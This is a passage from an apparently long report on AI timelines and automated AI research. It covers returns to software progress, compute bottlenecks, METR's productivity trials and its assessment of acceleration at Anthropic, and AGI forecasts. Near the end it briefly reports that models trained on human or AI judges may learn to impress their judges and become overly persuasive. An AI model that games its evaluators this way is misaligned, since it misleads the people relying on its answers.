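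Their median assumptions give p = 0.3, which brings both extremes closer to steady growth. At r = 0.7, the tenth doubling takes 13 months instead of 87. At r = 1.2, unlimited doublings would take almost 15 years instead of less than five. So when r is slightly above 1, progress accelerates, but not necessarily quickly.

### Estimates of r

Nobody can yet observe r for research done entirely by AI, so researchers usually estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the human research effort grew. Eth and Davidson collected several such estimates, most from Epoch AI.

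| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, by the amount of data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles of a standard type | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a kind of optimization | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant, because it uses the same kind of neural networks as current AI, but its plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4 includes values on both sides of the dividing line. Epoch measured research effort by counting people who had published in the field, which ignores how good they were. The figure for algorithms in general is even less reliable, because it compares a median improvement of 28% a year with growth of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

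Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software was between 1 and 4. Five months later, Davidson and Houlden started from the 1.4 for image recognition. They doubled it because more efficient training also produces more capable AI, and raised it again, to 4, to account for improvements made after the main training. They then lowered it to 3 because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, to 1.7 because those researchers could also pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen by the time AI could take over the research.

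The median of 1.2 thus depends on several large corrections, some of them guesses, and a modest change to any one would push it below 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 to reflect this uncertainty, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

They combined r with an initial jump in the speed of software progress. They started with AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their model, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the faster thinking multiplies that by 5.5, for a total of about 15. After considering other methods, they used a median of 8. In about 60% of their simulations, better software alone produced more than three years of recent AI progress in one year, and in about 20% it produced more than ten.

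### The loop while people still do some of the research

The condition that r exceeds 1 applies only after AI has taken over the research. Before then, doubling the software less than doubles the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculated how much AI would have to help for progress to accelerate without more human labor or hardware.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI's ability, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both recently grown about threefold a year, which implies that finding each doubling as quickly as the last takes about twice the effort. For AI to supply that extra effort, each 4.5-point gain must double what researchers achieve, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

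The actual gain appears to be smaller. Anthropic's newest models had risen 16 points since the company launched its coding tool in February 2025, and its staff reported a fourfold uplift, which works out to 9% per point, compounded. The true figure is probably lower, because staff may exaggerate and because labor is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and each point was becoming more valuable over that period, so the latest points may have been worth considerably more. The calculation also relies on a growth rate for research effort that excludes AI's own recent work, for lack of data.

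*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) borrows the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. For AI research, the number exceeds 1 when each improvement leads to further progress greater than the improvement itself. Fast progress does not by itself show that the number has passed 1, because a well-funded laboratory can advance quickly while below it. A slow laboratory can also pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. If companies learn from each other's improvements, the number for the whole field can exceed 1 even when no single company's does.

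### Whether a shortage of computation stops the loop

Many skeptics accept that AI could supply unlimited research labor but think it would make little difference. They argue that somebody has to train models to find out what works, and a million brilliant researchers would still have to share the same chips. When Forethought, a research organization, interviewed AI researchers for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog.

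Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the argument in mathematical form before disputing it. Let L be research labor and K computing power, both equal to 1 today. If the two matter equally at the start, the speed of software progress is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how well one can replace the other. When ρ is 0, this becomes Cotra's square-root formula and has no upper limit. When ρ is negative, progress can never exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times today's speed unless computing power grows. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a study of American manufacturing in which ρ was about −0.4. If AI research resembled a factory in this respect, even infinite labor would make software progress less than six times as fast.

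| Increase in research labor | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The disagreement matters much less at the top of the table than at the bottom. With ten times the labor, the results for the skeptic's factory and Cotra's laboratory differ by about a third. A shortage of computation is therefore a strong reason to doubt an explosion, but a fairly weak reason to doubt that a tenfold increase in labor would bring a milestone somewhat closer.

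Forethought doubts that figures from manufacturing apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, and applying their estimates to AI research means extending them to changes of a thousandfold or more. The estimates are also mostly short-term, made before factories have had time to reorganize around extra workers. Long-term estimates are closer to 0. Finally, the estimates are based on adding more workers, while AI could also supply smarter and faster ones.

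Another reply is that better algorithms would let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If each experiment needs half the computation, they can run twice as many. Skeptics can answer that researchers learn little about the largest models from small experiments, and that large experiments grow as fast as the models do. But over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so laboratories can now run fewer experiments at nearly full size. Forethought argues that if those experiments were indispensable, progress in algorithms would have slowed.

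That reply is good but incomplete, because some algorithms seem to help only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that efficiency has improved much faster for the largest models than for small ones. If this difference is inherent to the algorithms, AI could discover many improvements but have to wait for bigger computers to benefit from them. The difference may instead reflect what researchers looked for, since companies that expect to build larger models have little reason to search for methods that help small ones.

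Direct evidence from AI laboratories hasn't settled how easily labor can replace computation in AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this using data on four laboratories. Labor replaced computation easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the frontier.

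Forethought settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0, mainly because it finds the lower caps on speed implausible. That is a judgment about what unlimited superintelligent researchers could achieve, which no one has been able to observe. Forethought put the chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in under a year at only 10% to 40%.

All sides of the dispute also assume a fixed stock of chips, but the world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Kwa calculates that tripling a laboratory's computation makes its research about 1.6 times as productive, even with the same labor. More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which the company can spend on more chips to improve its AI further. This part of the feedback loop is slower because people have to build the data centers.

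### Choosing better experiments

If chips are scarce, research taste, the ability to pick experiments that are likely to succeed, could matter more than programming, partly because it wastes fewer chips. For example, if a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and one in 20 leads to an improvement, faster coding can help keep the chips busy, but it can't produce more than five improvements a month. A researcher who picks experiments that succeed one time in ten would produce ten on the same chips.

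The AI Futures Project asked eight AI researchers to imagine that every researcher at their company became as good as the best one. Their median guess, as reported by Forethought, was that progress would be six times as fast. Under Cotra's square-root rule, coding would have to become 36 times as fast to speed up software progress that much. The researchers were guessing about a situation no company has been in, though they know how much their colleagues differ in ability.

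Evidence about AI's own research judgment is mixed. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In the same month, as Kwa notes, the company said that AI's contribution was concentrated in "engineering execution rather than research judgment". Both can be true, because a model can do better in most comparisons between two options and still be poor at deciding which questions are worth asking. Research judgment is also harder to train than programming, because a laboratory may need months to find out that it chose the wrong project, whereas a faulty program fails its tests within seconds.

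### From faster AI research to human-level intelligence

AI will probably improve some parts of AI research long before others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates and then stalls. Suppose training has two stages that cost the same, and AI can improve only the second. Even if AI makes that stage free, training still costs half as much as before, and progress stalls until AI can improve the first stage too. Similarly, a piece of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can't become more than twice as fast.

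Automated programming is most useful where a computer can check the result, so the loop may also produce AI that is very good at improving algorithms but weaker elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could quickly lead to a Superhuman AI Researcher while leaving HLMI, which also requires skills such as surgery and house wiring, much further off. A narrow system might still discover a method, such as a way to learn from very few examples, that carries over to everything else.

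Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who both worked on that paper, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for each possible bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The loop's effect on the arrival date depends on how strong it is and when it takes effect. If human-level machine intelligence is 20 years away at the old pace, doubling the pace now would cut the wait to ten years, but doubling it ten years from now would cut the total wait only to 15. If eight of the 20 years are for building and testing robots, work that can't start until the AI is ready and that the loop doesn't speed up, the wait would be at least eight years even if AI research were infinitely fast.

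## What measurements of the speed-up have found

How much AI could speed the arrival of human-level machine intelligence depends partly on how much it already helps researchers. Measuring that help requires an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI, which can't be obtained just by watching people use it. Randomized trials can provide a good estimate, but METR's trials cover only ordinary programming, and AI has improved a great deal since the best of them. The evidence from inside AI companies is newer and more directly about AI research, but it comes from surveys, interviews and trends rather than randomized trials.

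### Slower with AI, and sure of the opposite

METR ran its first trial in early 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that 16 developers with moderate AI experience completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

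The developers took 19% longer with AI. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the trial had so few developers. One of them, writing on domenic.me, gives the 95% confidence interval as roughly 2% to 40% slower. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large speed-up for these developers, but the true slowdown could have been very small.

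That participant worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. People who have maintained such a project for years already know much of what an AI would have to work out from the code. METR's finding that outside contractors were much slower than maintainers supports this. A tool that greatly helps a newcomer could easily slow a maintainer down, so the result doesn't apply to all programmers even in 2025, and is a poor guide to what the systems of late 2026 can do.

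The developers' mistake about their own speed is likely to matter for longer. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, when it had made them about 0.84 times as fast, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the true figure. They made this mistake even though they had done similar tasks both with and without AI. Someone who uses AI for everything has less to compare it with and must imagine how long the work would have taken without it.

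### The developers who stayed away

METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools and discussed the results in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This time developers were between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast with AI as without it. METR thinks those figures are too low because the keenest AI users declined to take part. Participants had to do some of the work without AI, and fewer people were willing to do that.

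Suppose AI makes half of all developers three times as fast and the other half 1.1 times as fast. A trial that included everyone would show AI making the group about 1.6 times as fast, but if the first half declined to take part, the result would be only 1.1 times. The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to recruit people who will give it up, so this kind of trial works worst when uplift is large.

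### What people say about their own work

Surveys can estimate the speed-up without requiring anyone to stop using AI. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median answer was that AI tools had made people three times as fast but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR had expected speed to rise more than value. Someone who makes a chart in one hour instead of three has worked three times as fast, but has gained little if they would never have spent three hours on it.

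The same respondents estimated in retrospect that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the experienced developers in METR's trial. The two groups were different, and value is not the same as speed, but the contrast is a reason for caution about the estimates. METR also doubted that the estimates were the right size, partly because its own staff gave low ones.

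Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains. Their average estimate of uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, and by November some were informally reporting about 12. If they overestimated by as much as the developers in the trial, the real figures for April and November would be about 2.7 and 8. Nobody knows whether the same correction applies. Anthropic's staff have far more practice with AI than those developers had, but they are judging their own company's product.

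It is hard for employees to say how much more productive AI makes them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives one strict meaning for a fourfold uplift. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but did four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was this useful. An employee who has just finished a week's worth of coding in two days might still answer "four" without considering the meetings.

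Averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. *wunan's Shortform* discusses another Anthropic survey, in which the median estimate among heavy users was 2 but the mean was over 3, so a few people with very high estimates must have raised it.

Surveys can also mislead in the other direction. In its *Risk Report* of February 2026, Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models could not yet automate research. METR reviewed the argument and objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

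Counting code doesn't rely on people's memories, but Anthropic called the eightfold rise in its engineers' code output "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

These methods all try to measure how much AI helps individual people. Another approach is to ask whether AI systems have started improving faster, and then work out why. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, took this approach.

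Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. Between August 12 and October 29, METR staff spent as many hours at Anthropic as roughly 2.5 full-time workers would have. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that they did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models. They did see the models' scores and the dates when most employees could start using them.

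Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of analyzing the data, and other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The table converts these speeds into progress per year.

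| Analysis | Speed, compared with the earlier period | Months of earlier progress made in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the alternatives | 1.1 | 13 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 | 17 |
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| Highest of the alternatives | 2.9 | 35 |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, a limit that headlines tend to omit. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) begins by reporting that the company is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

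METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. If the pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times that level.

People still lead this research. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". The evidence so far supports the milder argument that AI makes human researchers faster.

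### Evidence that outsiders can't see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe important intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that the reasons behind the 80% figure are also missing.

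Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgment more than METR would like. That is easier because METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and its staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Evidence that changes doubters' minds deserves some weight even when nobody else can read it. But METR also states that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to interpret it.

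METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It reported that Anthropic canceled a planned check of how the company divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

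The redactions had already affected how Anthropic described its pace. In its public report in August, the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

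The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that the company reaches when automation has plausibly made progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's filing to go public says that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic already has.

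### Other explanations for the faster pace

More computation is the most obvious alternative. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, but companies also use chips to run experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more computing power to test their extra ideas. He uses Greenblatt's formula for combining labor and computation. If both grow by the same factor K, software progress grows by

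K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K,

and labor earns 55% of the credit. Applied to METR's 80%, this leaves 44% of the acceleration for AI and 36% for computation, with the last 20% still unexplained.

On those figures, AI alone would have raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.4 instead of 1.7. The formula also implies that AI has helped researchers less than one would infer from the pace. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labor if computation for experiments stays the same, but only 2.5 times as much if computation grows by the same factor.

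Tadepalli is inferring what Anthropic probably did with its chips, since the public assessment contains no figures for this. The researchers METR quoted give him some support. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), one of them was no longer short of code, only of ideas and computation. The argument is weak in assuming that extra computing power always costs the same, because chips are scarce and Anthropic may have to take them from customers or from training. But the cost of extra computation would have to grow about 2.5 times with every doubling to raise labor's share of the joint credit from 55% to 80%.

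METR's 80% could still be right, depending on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had made experiments easier to run, AI was the original cause of both increases. Separating the two is more useful for forecasting, because a company will eventually run out of chips to move from other work, whereas better AI can keep adding labor.

This complicates a conclusion that Tom Davidson drew from the assessment. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reasons that extra labor has already doubled the pace without running into a shortage of computation, which rules out the strongest claims that such a shortage would stop the loop. If computation for experiments grew along with labor, the doubling was a weaker test of those claims than he assumed. Davidson thinks a shortage could still slow progress later. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building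 AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

A single large improvement could also look like a lasting change of speed. Anthropic's Mythos models form a larger family than its earlier Opus models, and they scored unusually well. If the index had been rising by 15 points a year and one new model family added an extra seven points at once, the index would rise by 22 points that year, about one and a half times the old speed, and then by 15 again the next year.

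This explanation fits Anthropic's public models fairly well, but the scores of unreleased models count against it because they kept rising quickly after the jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the line after the jump rose 1.63 times as fast as the line before it. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and only recently reached double the old rate. That would make METR's average about right for today but too high for the year as a whole. The graph has too few points, and its error bars are too wide, to settle the matter.

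Unusually slow progress before October 2025 could also make the acceleration look larger than it is. dprkay reads the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which, with an acceleration of 1.9, implies about 15 a year before that date. If the normal rate was 18 points a year, the acceleration falls to 1.6. METR lists a slow earlier period among the reasons its estimate could be too high. The lower figure for all developers may be a sign of this, since one of METR's explanations for it is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low.

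METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with other companies weaker evidence about Anthropic's real progress. But if Anthropic had begun to train its models on more tasks that resemble the benchmarks, the index would have risen faster without an equal gain in ability elsewhere. Anthropic's models also now solve nearly every task in many of the benchmarks, so the newest scores depend on the few hard tasks that remain.

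Hiring is harder to rule out as an explanation than it looks. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned it, and one of them considered it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that readers can't assess, because Anthropic redacted everything except that it was a "non-AI factor".

### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI has published more about how its researchers use AI than about what they gain from it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a post from September, reported that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. It also announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected the overall pace of progress to rise less than coding speed or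 the number of experiments, because research has many other bottlenecks.

The company counted 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each human workday. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, this is 24.8 hours of running time, added up across agents that often work at the same time, and it doesn't show a 3.1-fold gain in productivity. Six hours an agent spends on a failed approach add as much to the total as six hours spent on a successful one.

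Spending has grown even faster. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values the researchers' use of agents at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Doubling every month would increase usage about 4,000-fold in a year, so growth must slow down soon. Spending measures what OpenAI puts into research rather than the results, and researchers may spend freely on tasks of little value when the company pays.

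Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research results. In August, the average number of experiments among OpenAI researchers who were running any reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. But The Rundown AI points out that the researchers also had more computing power, which makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from agents. Tadepalli raised the same difficulty about Anthropic. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours also needed a person to step in.

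The public evidence from Google is more limited. Naam used Google's figures on tasks that staff gave to AI to question METR's time horizons. Those figures show the length of task the AI could usually complete, but not how much faster staff worked or whether Google's models began to improve more quickly.

OpenAI measured how well 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. The measure is log-perplexity, which is lower when predictions are better. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it.

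The code was private, so OpenAI's competitors can't check the figures, but the models are less likely to have been trained on it than on a public benchmark. The factor of seven isn't comparable with METR's 1.9, because the same fall in log-perplexity doesn't always correspond to the same number of points on a capabilities index. The faster period covers less than a year. Log-perplexity also falls when a company trains a larger model on more data, so a few very large training runs could have caused the change without any help from AI. Figures for the computation used to train each of the 13 models would show whether their predictions improved more than their scale explains.

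## Why forecasts made in 2026 still differ by decades

METR's assessment of Anthropic changed some forecasts within days. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project said they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Six months earlier, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had put AGI in 2050, if it comes this century. Different milestones and survey dates explain some of this gap, but most of it comes from disagreement about how long it will take to automate the rest of human work once machines can program.

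### The AI Futures Project's new dates

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates in the group, gave the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group calculated from METR's figures that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as in the past, which put events five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI's effect would be that large by November.

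The forecasters then dated the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
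| Anthropic staff's own estimates of uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

For the February date, the forecasters ran the model many times with different assumptions and kept only the runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. When they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later, because AI's effect was then growing more slowly than in most of the runs they had kept.

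This is a sensible way to learn from a surprise if the surprise is real. But at the low end of METR's range, the total speed-up is 1.3 times and AI causes 80% of the gain. AI's own effect would then be only 1.24 times, hardly more than the figure the forecasters used for May. Most of the methods also depend on data from one company, so their rough agreement adds little evidence. Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the subject urgent, and they could not reach firm conclusions about why their earlier model had been wrong.

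### Other forecasts from 2026

Leaders of AI companies also tend to give early dates, typically two to five years away, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts. Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026) reported in October that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, expected AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, within two to three years. According to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), he thought in April that AGI was very likely within five years, and two months later he said three to five years, give or take a year at most.

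*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 people at leading AI companies, says the companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" but gives no date.

People at AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, and someone who thought AGI was fifty years away would be less likely to found such a company. But people at these companies also know more than outsiders about unreleased models, and Todd found that their leaders had been only slightly too optimistic about recent progress. The July signatories asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down, which would be an odd request if they only wanted to promote their products. Still, warning that a product may be dangerously powerful can also impress investors.

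Some predictions are too vague to compare with the rest. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, examined the predictions in the annual State of AI Report by the investor Nathan Benaich. The last of them is "AGI 2027", with no definition, so nobody will be able to score it fairly. Benaich scores his own predictions each year, and of the previous ten, two came true, five came partly true and three failed.

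In February 2026, the average forecast on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In 2020, the median forecast had put AGI 50 years away. However, the 2029 and 2033 dates were each two years later than the equivalent dates a year earlier.

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave a median of 2038 in an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July. His milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that is able to take over the world and that makes science and technology advance at least twice as fast. He thought it could easily take until the late 2030s or longer, but couldn't rule out nine months.

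| Forecaster | Made in | Milestone | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Demis Hassabis | October 2026 | All human cognitive abilities | Late 2028 to late 2029 | None stated |
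| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, including some robotics | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | None stated |
| Toby Ord | July 2026 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 | None stated |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | Median 2047 | If it arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in all mainly non-physical occupations | 25% by 2039, median 2050 | If it arrives before 2100 |

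### What the definitions explain

A Superhuman AI Researcher has to be good only at AI research, so the same person could expect one in 2027 and AGI, as the institute defines it, much later without contradiction. This difference in definitions accounts for part of the gap between the top and bottom of the table.

In other cases, the differences in definition make the disagreement harder to explain. TED-AI must beat the top experts, while the institute's AGI only has to beat a 90th-percentile professional. Metaculus includes robotics, which the institute leaves out, but its date is 17 years earlier than the experts' date. Ord's transformative AI must be able to take over the world, yet his median is 12 years earlier than the experts'. If everyone forecast the same milestone, some of these gaps would probably grow.

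The institute's requirements about price and panel agreement might add a few years, but they seem unlikely to add two decades.

Metaculus's date may be early for a different reason. 80,000 Hours points out that Metaculus's definition of AGI doesn't require an AI to work on long projects or come up with new scientific ideas. An AI could therefore meet the definition without being able to do most remote jobs.

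The gap is also wider than it looks, because the experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. If the chance of that is 80%, an overall 50% chance of AGI corresponds to the 62.5% point of their forecast (50/80). That point falls around 2057, between the 50% point in 2050 and the 75% point in 2065.

### What changed between May and November

The panel answered between April 20 and May 11, before much of the evidence that changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts was available. Revisions by people who published several forecasts this year suggest how much that evidence might have changed the panel's answers. The middle of Hassabis's range moved from about mid-2030 in June to spring 2029 in October. Kokotajlo went from an even chance within about 28 months to thinking a Superhuman AI Researcher likely within 14.

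If the panel's experts have also moved their median about a year earlier, they now expect AGI around 2049. But if they have halved the remaining wait, as Kokotajlo roughly did, it has fallen from 24 years to 12 and they now expect AGI in 2038, the same year as Ord.

Their earlier behavior suggests a smaller change. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the predictions that 264 experts and superforecasters made in summer 2025 and spring 2026 about AI's impact by 2040, as rated on the Technological Richter Scale. The experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, even though AI's mathematics and programming scores had risen sharply at the end of 2025. Forecasters could, however, keep the same prediction of AI's impact by 2040 and still change their date for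 AGI.

### How long after programming?

The same survey included a programming milestone, which helps show where the panel and the AI Futures Project disagree. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. The experts therefore allowed about 20 years between that milestone and AGI, and the superforecasters allowed 19. Lifland and colleagues think TED-AI could easily follow a Superhuman AI Researcher within a year.

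Part of those 20 years is for automating the rest of programming. Raising the time horizon from eight hours to a work-year of 2,000 hours takes eight doublings, or 32 months at four months each. That leaves about 17 years for everything else, which is the largest difference between the two groups.

The eight-hour milestone may already have passed. METR's November measurements put the leading systems' 50% horizon at about a working week, and 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter, which would be seven to ten hours. If so, the experts' date for programming was three or four years too late. If they still expect AGI 20 years after the milestone, their median moves only to 2046. To reach a date near the AI Futures Project's, they would also have to conclude that the gap between the milestone and AGI is much shorter than 20 years.

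### Work that is hard to check

Most professional work, unlike programming, has no automatic test. Ord thinks this is true even of parts of mathematics. AI can try to prove a formal statement, but there are infinitely many true statements and most are dull, so somebody has to choose which ones are worth proving. Some of the best mathematics also creates new questions. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could have asked how much information a noisy channel can carry.

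AI's recent work in mathematics is some evidence against this argument. When AI disproved a famous conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points, it connected two areas of mathematics that nobody had known were related, which gave mathematicians new ideas to borrow. Ord found this impressive, and his July interview took place before AI apparently solved the Navier–Stokes problem and hundreds of others. None of these results is a new theory on the scale of Shannon's, but very few mathematicians ever produce one, and human-level machine intelligence doesn't require it.

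When a task has no automatic test, companies can train AI on the judgments of human experts or other AI systems, but the AI may learn to impress its judges. Ord suspects this has already happened to current models, which he finds useful but too geared toward persuasion. In an hour of conversation, he expects at least one blatant error, plus others that only a specialist would notice.

People also learn good judgment from slow and unreliable feedback. Suppose a research project takes six months to show whether its idea was good. A scientist working on one project at a time would see about 80 results in a 40-year career. A thousand copies of an AI, each working on a different project, would see 1,000 in the first six months. To benefit, the company would need enough computing power for all those projects and a way to combine what the copies learned. Slow feedback is a good reason to expect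 AI's judgment to improve later than its programming, but it doesn't clearly justify a delay of 17 years.

### Skills learned on the job

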